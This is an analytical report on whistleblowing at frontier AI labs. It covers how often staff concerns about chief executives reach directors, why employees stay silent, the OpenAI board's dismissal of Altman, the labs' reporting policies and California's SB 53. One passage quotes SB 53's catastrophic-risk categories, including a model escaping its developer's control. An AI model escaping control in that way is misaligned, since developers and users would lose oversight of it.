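Fraud investigators have the best data on wrongdoing at the top of companies. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) is based on members' accounts of 2,402 cases they investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of those tips, so they helped expose roughly a quarter of all cases.

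Owners and executives committed 16% of the frauds, up from 12% in ACFE's first report in 1996. Their frauds caused a median loss of $475,000 and went undetected for a median of 23 months, compared with $50,000 and 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees. The longer duration suggests that people are slower to notice or report fraud by their leaders. Executives may also be better at hiding it, because they can override the checks that would catch ordinary employees.

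ACFE is one of the few sources to list the board as a recipient of whistleblowers' reports. Among whistleblowers who told a person instead of using a formal mechanism, 32% first told their direct supervisor, and no more than 13% first told the board or its audit committee. Directors often heard nothing even after the company had found the fraud. Investigators said somebody alerted the board in 25% of cases and management in 64%. Many of these frauds were too small for a board to care about, and some of the victims were small businesses that may have had no real board. Even at a large company, though, a lack of reports to directors doesn't show that there are no concerns.

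The 43% is the share of *discovered* frauds that came to light through a tip, so it doesn't measure how often people report fraud. ACFE's members also chose which cases to submit, and the cases cover only occupational fraud. A chief executive who gives directors a false account of a safety review has not committed occupational fraud unless he enriches himself by misusing the company's resources. ACFE's figures therefore exclude nearly everything OpenAI's directors complained about, except possibly some of the questions about Altman's outside interests.

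*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied every reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played a larger role in exposing fraud than investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission. People were more likely to blow the whistle if they had good access to information or could earn a reward for it. The study includes only frauds that became public, so it shows who exposes fraud but not how often employees who knew about one stayed quiet.

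The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 makes it possible to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen's former clients came under extra scrutiny, which made investigators more likely to find frauds that had begun earlier. If those clients had committed fraud about as often as other companies, the difference between the two groups' detection rates shows how much ordinary scrutiny misses. By this estimate, only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%). The share detected may be even lower, since the extra scrutiny presumably missed some frauds too.

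If people discover a third of frauds, and tips expose 43% of those, as in ACFE's data, tips would expose only about 14 of every 100 frauds. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different kinds of fraud.

The four public cases at the labs probably reflect more than the roughly 12 complaints they would imply if a third became public, as with securities fraud. Securities fraud costs investors money, and they, the press and several regulators have reasons to look for it, while nobody outside a lab routinely checks whether its chief executive has been candid with the board. However, the OpenAI cases had a better chance than most of becoming public because they ended in a dismissal.

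### When the director keeps quiet

A concern can also reach one director and go no further. In the worldwide survey for EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 43% of board members said that in the previous two years they had chosen not to report a concern about misconduct in their organisation, compared with 19% of employees. Four in ten board members also said they had faced retaliation after an issue was reported, or had seen someone else suffer for reporting one.

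Directors see more of a company's serious business than most employees do, so they have more chances to keep quiet about something. The question covered all misconduct, and some directors may have reasonably decided that a rumour was not worth passing on. The answers still matter for counting how often concerns reach directors, because a complaint that a director hears over dinner and never mentions to the rest of the board counts as having reached a director, even though it has had almost no chance of becoming public or changing anything.

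### How often boards remove chief executives for misconduct

Dismissals are easier to count than complaints because companies must announce a chief executive's departure. Large US companies dismiss about 2% of their chief executives each year, mostly for poor results.

The consultancy PwC tracked why chief executives left the world's 2,500 largest listed companies. In 2018, 17.5% of the companies changed their chief executive. About a fifth of those departures were forced, and PwC attributed 39% of the forced departures to ethical lapses. That works out to about 1.4% of the chief executives, or 35 people, forced out for ethical lapses that year.

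PwC's definition of an ethical lapse included scandals caused by other employees as well as the chief executive's own conduct, and accusations of sexual misconduct ended many careers in 2018. For both reasons, 1.4% is probably too high for an ordinary year. But boards often let an executive they no longer trust retire, officially for family reasons, and such cases don't appear among forced departures. Altman might not appear in an annual count either, because he was back in his job before the end of the month.

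If the five labs' boards removed chief executives at a rate of 1.4% a year, there would be about 0.3 removals in 23 company-years, and around a 27% chance of at least one. So Altman's dismissal does not by itself show that boards of AI labs remove their leaders more often than other boards do.

Nobody can calculate the rate of complaints from the rate of removals either, because no source gives the fraction of serious complaints that lead to a removal. A removal rate of 1.4% a year would imply serious complaints about 4% of chief executives a year if one complaint in three led to a removal, and about 28% if one in 20 did. OpenAI's experience in 2023 may also have made directors elsewhere less willing to act on a complaint.

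### What AI lab employees know about their own channels

A survey of lab employees could replace some of this guesswork. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, designed one with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers which concerns people might raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. As of early December 2026, AIWI had promised a report but did not appear to have published any results.

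The survey is anonymous and every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. This protects employees who would otherwise not take part, but it means that nobody can check who answered or work out a proper response rate. AIWI tries to screen out impostors with questions that only someone inside a lab could easily answer. People with a grievance may be more eager to take part, and those who are most afraid may not take part at all.

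Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked its employees whether they would support internal whistleblower channels. A company might reasonably object to an outside group contacting its staff, but researchers may then know least about the labs whose employees are hardest to reach.

Until AIWI publishes its results, the evidence consists of interviews. *Call on AI Companies* reports that many current and former employees do not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One said "I'm not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures" and found it uncomfortable to ask. Another expected subtle consequences for making an official report, though not dismissal. The appeal gives no numbers, and its organisers were campaigning for better policies, so the interviews show that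 some employees have these doubts, but not how many.

Even a very good survey of staff would reveal little about how candid chief executives are with their boards. Perhaps ten people at each lab could notice that the board has been told something false. At six labs that makes 60 people, and if a tenth of them responded, there would be only six answers. Asking former directors would be more useful. There are only a few dozen of them, they know what they heard, and they could say how many complaints they received without naming anyone.

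### The range

Since 2022, at least one frontier lab has had a dispute in which staff complained to directors about top executives, and that dispute involved at least three complaints. The record of public disputes is consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.1% to 24% per company per year. The rate for all disputes could be several times higher, and the evidence sets no maximum, because nobody knows how many boards have dealt with one in private.

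The evidence does not support a useful range for the share of concerns that reach a director. Between 50% and 72% of employees report misconduct, but nearly all of them tell someone other than a director. The figure also can't be applied to the few executives who know most about a chief executive, because they are too different from those employees. Murati gave Altman her criticisms in writing about a year before the directors acted on them, so some concerns take a long time to reach the board.

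## What makes staff speak to directors or stay silent

An executive who thinks the chief executive is misleading the board has to guess whether a director will believe the complaint, whether the board would act on it, and what they might lose by complaining. Sutskever considered Altman's removal for at least a year before he approached the independent directors, and other people with similar doubts may never approach anyone.

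### The decision a senior employee faces

Let *b* be the chance that a director believes the complaint, and *a* the chance that the board then acts on it successfully. The complaint works with probability *p* = *b* × *a* and brings a change that the employee values at *V*. If it fails, the chief executive is still in charge and may learn who complained, which costs the employee *K*. Speaking up is worthwhile when

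*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *K*

Suppose *b* is 40% and *a* is 25%. Then *p* is 10%, and the change has to be worth more than nine times the harm from failure. If *b* rises to 60% and *a* to 50%, *p* is 30%, and the change has to be worth only about 2.3 times that harm. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the chance of success matters. A successful complaint also restrains or removes the person most likely to retaliate.

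However, a complaint's success has to last. Sutskever's complaint led to Altman's dismissal, but within a week Altman was back and Sutskever was leaving the board. Such a reversal may be worse for the person who complained than a director's polite refusal to listen, because by then everyone knows who complained.

### What employees keep to themselves

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people who worked full-time in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising while studying part-time for business degrees at an American university. Thirty-four remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a superior, and only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up at work.

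The subject they most often avoided was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. A fifth had kept quiet about a question of ethics or fairness. Most gave more than one reason for their silence:

| Reason for staying silent | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Their own inexperience or low rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| An organisation closed to criticism from below | 30% |
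| Damage to working relationships | 27.5% |
| Speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Harm to somebody else | 20% |
| An unsupportive or unapproachable boss | 20% |

More people feared a bad reputation than feared punishment. Milliken and her co-authors speculate that being labelled a "troublemaker" could do as much harm as punishment, because colleagues may trust the person less and leave them out of discussions. The person then finds it harder to get help, does worse work and misses promotion. A chief technology officer would be especially vulnerable, since the job is mostly getting other people to cooperate. Even if a board orders the chief executive not to dismiss someone, it can hardly make him keep confiding in them.

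The sample was small, and the interviews were about bosses, not directors. A chief scientist can't cite low rank as a reason for silence, although he usually has more to lose than a junior consultant. The decision was also less calculated than the formula suggests. Milliken and her co-authors cite evidence that frightened people more easily remember frightening examples, and so probably overestimate the danger. One man in finance, who got on well with his bosses, saw them easing out a co-worker for no clear reason. He felt "a moral imperative to act" but in the end "did nothing."

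### Senior leaders and unspoken rules

Whether staff speak up depends on senior leaders as well as line managers. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010) draws on 89 interviews at a high-tech multinational, in two manufacturing and two research units whose staff had given very different answers to survey questions about speaking up. When employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or futile, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their own boss.

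For many of a lab's safety staff, the chief executive is probably within that range. A researcher whose manager welcomes criticism may still keep quiet after seeing how the chief executive treats critics. Later research suggests that the immediate boss also has some influence. In a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, people who felt powerless were more likely to stay silent, according to a summary by NYU Stern. The effect was much weaker when they thought their supervisor was open to input.

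An approachable director might have the same effect, though these studies did not test that. OpenAI's staff had few chances to learn whether their directors were approachable. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at the company's offices about as often as the board met, and he didn't think Toner came to every meeting in person.

Some employees stay silent without feeling any fear. In four studies, Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, examined beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted and rarely examine. Interviews at a large corporation suggested that such beliefs held people back even from suggestions meant to help the company. A survey then checked whether the beliefs were common elsewhere. The last two studies measured five of them and found that they helped to predict silence beyond what other known causes explained. The blog post *Implicit voice theories*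 (2012) lists the five:

- the boss will take criticism of a practice as criticism of himself
- you need solid data or a solution before you speak
- you shouldn't go over the boss's head
- you shouldn't embarrass the boss
- speaking up damages your career

Detert and Edmondson found that silence can come from a "sense of inappropriateness" instead of intense fear, according to Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*. A complaint to a director about the chief executive by definition breaks the unwritten rule against going over the boss's head, and probably the one against embarrassing the boss in public. A promise of protection from retaliation will do little to persuade someone who feels that such a complaint is inappropriate.

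A direct question from a director might work better, because an employee who answers one has not gone over anybody's head. Murati's behaviour fits this. She took her criticisms to Altman first, and by one account she spoke to the board only after Sutskever sent Toner to her.

A whole workplace may share these beliefs, not just its more cautious members. Knoll, Neves and colleagues (2022) studied them as part of an organisation's culture. If that is the better description, a newly hired executive with no fear of the chief executive would still pick up these beliefs from colleagues within a few months.

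### Why people wait for each other

In Milliken's interviews, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet thought that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Later research suggests that a problem can be less likely to reach the top when many people know about it.

*The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) combined a study of teams at a large electronics company, covering 132 employees and their managers, with two experiments, one on 163 undergraduates and one on 440 working adults (sample sizes from Maryland Smith, *The Science of Open Secrets at Work*, 2019). In all three, people were less willing to raise a problem the more widely they thought it was known. This held even after the researchers allowed for whether people felt safe and whether they thought speaking up would make a difference. The result is an important correction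 to earlier research, which had concentrated on danger and futility, because people can feel safe and expect speaking up to help, yet still leave it to somebody else.

Game theorists call a similar situation the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose everyone gains 2 units if at least one person speaks, and each person who speaks loses 1. If only one person knows of the problem, that person will speak, since 2 is more than 1. When *n* people know and each decides independently, in the stable outcome each stays silent with probability *s*, where *s* to the power *n* − 1 equals the loss divided by the gain, here ½.

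| People who know | Chance that each one speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |

Hussain and her co-authors expected the effect to be strongest when colleagues had good relationships with managers, because each person could then assume that someone else was well placed to speak. The executives around a chief executive are in the same position with the board. Each may assume that the chief scientist, who is a director, has already told the other directors.

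Staff also stay silent when they don't know what their colleagues think. Suppose three executives each privately distrust the chief executive. Each guesses that any one colleague has a 20% chance of agreeing, and will go to the board only if the chance that at least one of the other two would back them up is above 50%. Each therefore puts the chance of support at 1 − 0.8², or 36%, and all three stay silent even though they agree. If one confides in another, both learn that they have an ally and are ready to speak.

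The first person to confide in a colleague takes a risk, since the colleague may be loyal to the chief executive and tell him. A careful person drops hints instead. Sutskever reportedly did something like this when he told Toner to talk to Murati and kept his own opinion to himself.

In the volunteer's dilemma, people are less likely to speak when they know that others are informed, because they can leave the problem to someone else. The three executives, however, need to learn about one another before any of them will speak. A colleague who agrees with you and promises to confirm your account makes a director more likely to believe you, and makes it harder for the chief executive to punish you alone.

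Seeing a co-worker speak up can also inspire people to do so themselves, as *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* reports from an experiment and a study of people's day-to-day experiences at work. A private conversation with a director can't have this effect because nobody else sees it. Sutskever's secrecy protected him, but it also kept other people with doubts from learning that he shared them.

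### Unvested shares and exit agreements

AI labs pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees earn them gradually by staying. Someone with $12 million of shares vesting evenly over four years still has $9 million to lose after one year. If a complaint raises the chance of dismissal by 20 percentage points, the expected loss is $1.8 million. Even vested shares may give people a reason to keep quiet, because a public quarrel over the chief executive could reduce the share price.

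There is some evidence of this effect at ordinary companies. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied companies that had broken financial reporting rules. While misreporting, these companies gave ordinary staff more stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) than comparable companies did. The misreporting companies that faced no whistleblowing allegations had granted options averaging 2.44% of their shares, compared with 1.37% at those that did.

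That pattern fits companies buying silence, but a company whose share price is rising may also hand out more options and give its staff less to complain about. In a published *Discussion of* the paper, Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out an argument for the opposite effect among executives. People who own shares want the company to do well over many years, so they gain by stopping a fraud before it grows. An executive who expects to sell next month could make the opposite decision from one who owns the same number of shares but expects to hold them for a decade.

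OpenAI went further and threatened shares that staff had already earned. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* recounts a May 2024 report by Kelsey Piper of Vox that the company's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising it for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. According to NBC Los Angeles, former employees in effect had to sign or lose their vested shares.

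Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He said the provision should never have been in its documents and he had not known about it. Business Insider reported that Vox then questioned this denial and published incorporation papers he had signed, dated 10 April 2023. Chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely, so the signature is only moderate evidence against his denial. A director could have asked who drafted the papers and what that person had told Altman about them.

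On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not. It apologised for not changing the language sooner. According to Quartz, the company also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as a majority, so some former staff presumably still could not criticise the company.

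The ban applied to people who left, so a serving executive could talk to a director without breaking it. It could still have discouraged internal complaints, because anyone who expected to lose their job for complaining also had to expect a choice between staying silent and losing their shares. Former employees no longer had a boss to fear, but the ban gave them a strong reason not to tell anyone what they had seen. Their silence would also have made it harder for people still at OpenAI to learn that others shared their doubts. But many employees may have learned of the terms only when they resigned, in which case the terms couldn't have affected whether they complained while they worked there.

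### Friends, rivals and the mission

An employee deciding whether a director will listen naturally considers how close that director is to the chief executive. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2014), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds*, measured the share of a company's top executives and directors who were appointed during the chief executive's tenure. Where this share was higher, fraud was more likely, detection was less likely, and the chief executive was more likely to keep the job after fraud was discovered. Of the safeguards they examined, only an independent audit committee helped counteract the effect. Ties from a shared university, former employer or club mostly had no significant effect on detection.

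An old friendship may matter less than who was in charge when the director arrived. Of the board that dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on, so most of the directors who could hear a complaint about Altman today joined while he was chief executive. That gives an employee some reason to doubt that they would listen, though they may be willing to. The study was also about fraud, not about what employees expect of directors.

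Anthropic's founders have unusually strong ties. All seven left OpenAI together. Former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not serious enough about safety or trustworthy enough to control the technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei. A founder who came to doubt Amodei could probably tell him so frankly, but going to the board would be much harder because he and his sister both sit on it. An ordinary employee, one of more than 5,000, might reasonably expect the founders to support each other.

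Belief in a lab's mission can lead staff to speak to directors or to stay silent. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 wrote in the letter by Korbak and colleagues that its mission "has been central to our lives", and they urged their former colleagues to keep holding the company to it. Someone who feels this strongly assigns a high value to *V* and may accept serious personal consequences for speaking. But someone equally committed may think that only this company, under this chief executive, can achieve the mission, and conclude that a scandal would do more harm than a few misleading reports to the board.

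Competition strengthens that second argument. In October 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic by saying that its efforts to raise safety standards across the industry were "hugely more effective" if the company was at the frontier (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). An employee who agrees may fear that a fight over the chief executive would let a less careful rival get ahead. But this fear applies more to a complaint about the pace of development than to one about candour, because directors can insist on truthful reports without delaying any models, and even replacing the chief executive need not slow the company down for long.

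Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." Anthropic's spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

Competition for staff makes it easy to find another job, so complaining is less risky. It also makes leaving more attractive than complaining, as it was for Anthropic's founders. Some people speak only after they have moved. Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a court brief in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. One of them, Todor Markov, was by then working at Anthropic. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to employees, according to Fortune (2025). Altman later told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy. Markov's new job protected him from OpenAI but gave him a reason to want it embarrassed,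 and he made his statement to a judge more than a year after the old board had gone.

### A grandson at Theranos and a vice-president at Enron

Tyler Shultz had unusually easy access to a director at the blood-testing company Theranos, because his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, sat on its board. Tyler joined the company in 2013, soon after university, and became convinced that the laboratory was mishandling its quality checks. In 2014 he emailed the founder and chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes. Her deputy, Sunny Balwani, sent a scathing reply, and Tyler resigned. He told his grandfather what he had seen, but George Shultz trusted Holmes and did not believe him.

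An employee who can reach a director may still not be believed. George Shultz, a Theranos director, had no training in laboratory science, so he had to decide which of two people he knew to believe. Elizabeth Holmes was a celebrated entrepreneur, and his grandson Tyler was a new graduate who had worked at the company for less than a year. Being family may even have hurt Tyler, because it is easy to treat a grandson's warning as youthful impatience. Erika Cheung, a laboratory colleague, shared Tyler's doubts and later wrote to federal regulators. Finding an ally can help an employee decide to speak without convincing a director.

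Theranos's lawyers pursued Shultz after he became a source for The Wall Street Journal, and his family reportedly spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. Holmes denied intending to deceive anyone, but in January 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at the energy company Enron, took her concerns to the chief executive instead of the board. In August 2001 she wrote to Kenneth Lay, who was also the chairman, that she feared Enron would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals." She was mainly concerned about partnerships run by the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. She apparently thought Lay did not know how bad things were, which would have made him the right person to tell.

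Lay met her and ordered a review, but gave it to Enron's regular law firm, which had advised on some of the deals in question. The firm saw no need for a wider investigation. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December. A jury convicted Lay of fraud in 2006, and he died before sentencing. He always maintained his innocence.

Watkins raised *b* in the formula by choosing someone who would take her seriously, but *a* then depended on an executive whose own company was under suspicion. If she had written to the directors, they could have chosen other lawyers. Her choice of the executive fits the rule against going over the boss's head. Milliken and her co-authors recount that Watkins later testified that Enron had "a culture of intimidation" and that its shaky finances were widely known, which would mean that many of her colleagues knew enough to write the same letter.

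Someone in power listened to both Tyler Shultz and Watkins, but the director Shultz spoke to did not believe him, and the chief executive Watkins spoke to did not act effectively. Sutskever was more successful at first, because he had a colleague's screenshots and the directors were already worried.

### What the OpenAI record supports

At OpenAI, the best-supported condition for speaking to directors is a chance that doing so would change something. Sutskever testified that he had waited for a board less friendly to Altman. That is direct evidence about his own decision, and it supports the importance of directors' ties to the chief executive too. His demotion in October 2023 may also have left him with less to lose.

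There is weaker evidence that executives were waiting for each other. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that two executives "suddenly started telling us about their experiences" with Altman, which they had not felt comfortable sharing before. She said they used the phrase "psychological abuse", according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*. Altman said he significantly disagreed with her recollection.

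If Toner is right, two people who had kept quiet began to talk at about the same time. They may have discovered that they agreed with each other. But three directors had recently left, and those who remained had doubts of their own and may have asked them. Toner's account doesn't show which explanation is right, and more than one may be true.

Toner also said that employees were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She was giving a second-hand account and defending her own decision, but Sutskever's memo also alleged retaliation against Murati. Murati had been willing to criticise Altman to his face in 2022. If he did punish her for such criticism, as the memo alleged, she had learned from experience that speaking up could get her punished. Toner added that some executives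 had since tried to "minimise" what they told the board. People might well do that once the man they had complained about was back in charge. But Murati says she never wanted him dismissed. If so, she may only have been correcting an exaggeration.

The other conditions are still conjecture. Shares gave employees a reason to support Altman in November 2023, after the directors had acted, but that is little evidence of who had kept quiet earlier. No published account shows that an exit agreement stopped a serving employee from approaching a director. Belief in the mission did influence the argument over his return, because executives told the board that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would betray its purpose. It is unknown whether the same belief, or the fear of helping a rival, had kept anyone silent beforehand.

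The record is also one-sided, because nearly everyone in it eventually spoke. To learn what keeps people quiet, a researcher would have to compare Sutskever and Murati with people who distrusted Altman in 2023 but told no director. The lawyers in Musk's case had little reason to look for such people.

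## Formal reporting channels and the law

According to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, the company opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, five months after its board dismissed Altman. California has since required the largest AI developers to provide an anonymous channel. An executive with doubts like Sutskever's could now file a report instead of calling a director.

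Whether a report would work better than a call depends on who receives it, who can see or stop it, and who investigates. Companies mostly design hotlines for complaints about colleagues and middle managers, and the people who run them usually answer to the chief executive through one or two managers. That hardly matters for a routine complaint, such as one about an expense claim, but it could let the chief executive see or stop a complaint about their own conduct.

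### A complaint about the chief executive at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct, mainly breaches of law or company policy, from AI safety concerns, which are good-faith worries that a model could do harm. A chief technology officer might believe that the chief executive told directors a model had passed a safety review when it had not.

She could report this as misconduct to her manager (the chief executive), Compliance, human resources, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, which Compliance runs. OpenAI gives these only as examples, so she could presumably report to a board member, though none is listed. Compliance aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, and OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it. An investigator, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security, then collects documents, interviews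 people and takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on an outcome.

A chief executive reports only to the board, but OpenAI sets out no separate procedure for complaints about its chief executive. It says only that it "may also notify" the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious enough. A good head of compliance would call the committee's chair the same day, but a nervous one could spend weeks deciding whether the allegation was credible, while several of the chief executive's subordinates knew about it.

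Someone who believes the chief executive has misled the directors can raise it as an AI safety concern, which OpenAI's Compliance team reviews with technical experts. They may conclude that the right people are already handling the decision, or pass the concern to senior leadership, the staff Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The review aims to find out whether the decision-makers have "sufficient information", so it suits a complaint about misinformed directors. The committee is also well placed to hear such a complaint, because it can halt a release and, under OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, approves the company's safety framework. However, OpenAI stresses that this review is not a formal investigation, so the directors might learn that a model needed another test without anyone asking whether the chief executive had lied to them.

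AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier lab's, and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the three-page 2024 version. It also found no separate path for complaints about senior leaders, no appeal, and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. OpenAI may handle such cases sensibly in practice, but a frightened executive can rely only on the written policy.

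OpenAI's rules could also make the informal route riskier. Its examples of misconduct include "using non-approved communication channels", which might well cover a memo like the one Sutskever sent by disappearing email. But its definition of retaliation includes isolating someone because they raised a concern, which is close to the "subtle retaliation" Sutskever alleged against Altman.

### Anthropic and the other labs

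Anthropic has published a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of its most capable models. Staff can report these anonymously through software from NAVEX. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the rules. Other misconduct falls under separate policies, which were not public when AIWI reviewed this one in December 2025.

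An Anthropic employee wrote online, apparently in 2024, that staff who distrusted this officer could report to the board instead. Daniela Amodei was then the board member responsible for such reports. This would work for complaints about most executives, but a complaint about Dario Amodei would have gone to his sister. Anthropic may have changed the arrangement since then. If it hasn't, the simplest fix is to give the role to a director elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

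Employees could also take their concerns to the trustees. The trustees have received reports on models' capabilities and safeguards before release, so a chief executive who falsified those reports would be misleading them as well as the directors. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a channel for staff to reach the trustees, though nothing stops an employee from writing to a trustee. The trustees could not order an inquiry by management, but they could question the directors they elect.

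Other companies have told outsiders more than they have published. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records at least one lab's statement that its whistleblowing staff could investigate senior management on their own initiative and hire outside experts without approval. Investigating a complaint about a chief executive requires these powers. However, this is the company's own account, and staff who are allowed to investigate their boss may still be reluctant to do so.

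Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policies when AIWI checked in January 2026. All three belong to companies with listed shares, so the federal rules described below apply. xAI's parent, SpaceX, has gone public (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). At Meta and SpaceX, however, even a perfect reporting channel would deliver a complaint about the chief executive to directors whom the chief executive can replace.

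### Who and what California's SB 53 covers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also give certain staff an anonymous way to report to the company.

These "covered employees" are the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model that then injures someone. Contractors are not covered. A head of safety clearly qualifies, and a chief technology officer who supervises safety work probably does. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that most staff whose work relates to AI safety are likely covered, but that courts may have to settle the question.

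A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53 itself or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The second category is narrow. The model has to threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It also has to do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
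- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

The Institute for Law & AI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, and that hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents might not count either.

After someone reports a concern, the company must tell them every month how its investigation is going and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If reports arrive evenly through the quarter and the company shares them on the last day, directors wait six or seven weeks on average and 13 at most. That is too slow for a release due next week, but much shorter than the year Sutskever spent considering Altman's removal.

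If a covered employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the report with that person. But the statute doesn't forbid anyone to show it to an accused chief executive, and the other officers who work for him still receive it and could tell him. The statute also lets the company decide who investigates. Even so, management may not keep the report from the independent directors for longer than a quarter, and no law guaranteed OpenAI's directors such access in 2023.

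AIWI noticed that OpenAI's policy omits both the monthly updates and the quarterly reports to directors. The company has to provide them anyway, but employees who read only the policy would not know that.

SB 53 also bans retaliation, but it may not protect someone who privately calls a director. The ban covers reports to federal authorities, California's attorney general, anyone in the company with authority over the person reporting, and covered colleagues whose job lets them investigate or fix the problem. An independent director may fit neither internal category. The board as a whole has authority over everyone in the company, but a single director normally can't give orders to anyone and is not an employee. A court might protect a chief scientist who telephoned one director, but he could not be sure of that beforehand. The ban does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

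An employee who sues need only show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. These rules give the employee a real advantage in a case like the 2026 dismissals at OpenAI, where the two sides give different accounts, provided that the report was of a protected kind. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, so the threat of a private lawsuit is a stronger deterrent.

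### Whether lying to the board qualifies

Dishonesty toward a board is not, by itself, something that SB 53 covers. There are two ways in which it might become so.

The statute bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. The wording does not limit the ban to public statements, so an employee could argue that a false report to directors breaks it. But the ban applies to statements by the developer, and a court might well decide that a chief executive who misleads the board is deceiving the developer rather than speaking for it. The Institute for Law & AI treats the ban as applying to what companies publish. The statute also exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, which would protect an executive who had simply misunderstood a test.

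The second way, through the developer's published framework, is more promising. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, which has to describe the internal governance behind its safety work. If a company commits in its framework to giving a board committee accurate test results before every release, then misleading the committee about those results breaches the framework, and therefore the law. Directors who want staff to report such deception could ask management to add that commitment.

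Most of the complaints about Altman would probably fail even so. If SB 53 had applied in 2022 and 2023, the likely results would have been:

| Allegation | Could a covered employee have reported it? |
|---|---|
| False account to directors of GPT-4's safety approvals | Possibly, if the published framework required the approvals |
| No notice to directors of ChatGPT's launch | Only if the framework promised them notice |
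| Undisclosed ownership of the Startup Fund | No |
| Misreported legal advice about a safety review | Possibly, if the framework required the review |
| False account of one director's view of another | No |

Altman denies that he meant to deceive anyone, and the table shows only which allegations the law would let someone raise.

California's older whistleblower law is broader. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague who can investigate. A chief executive's breach of duty to the board might count as a violation, but the law refers to statutes, rules and regulations, while that duty comes mainly from court decisions. OpenAI tells its staff that the attorney general's hotline takes reports of violations of "fiduciary responsibility", the duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else. An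 executive could therefore report the chief executive's dishonesty to a public authority more confidently than to a director.

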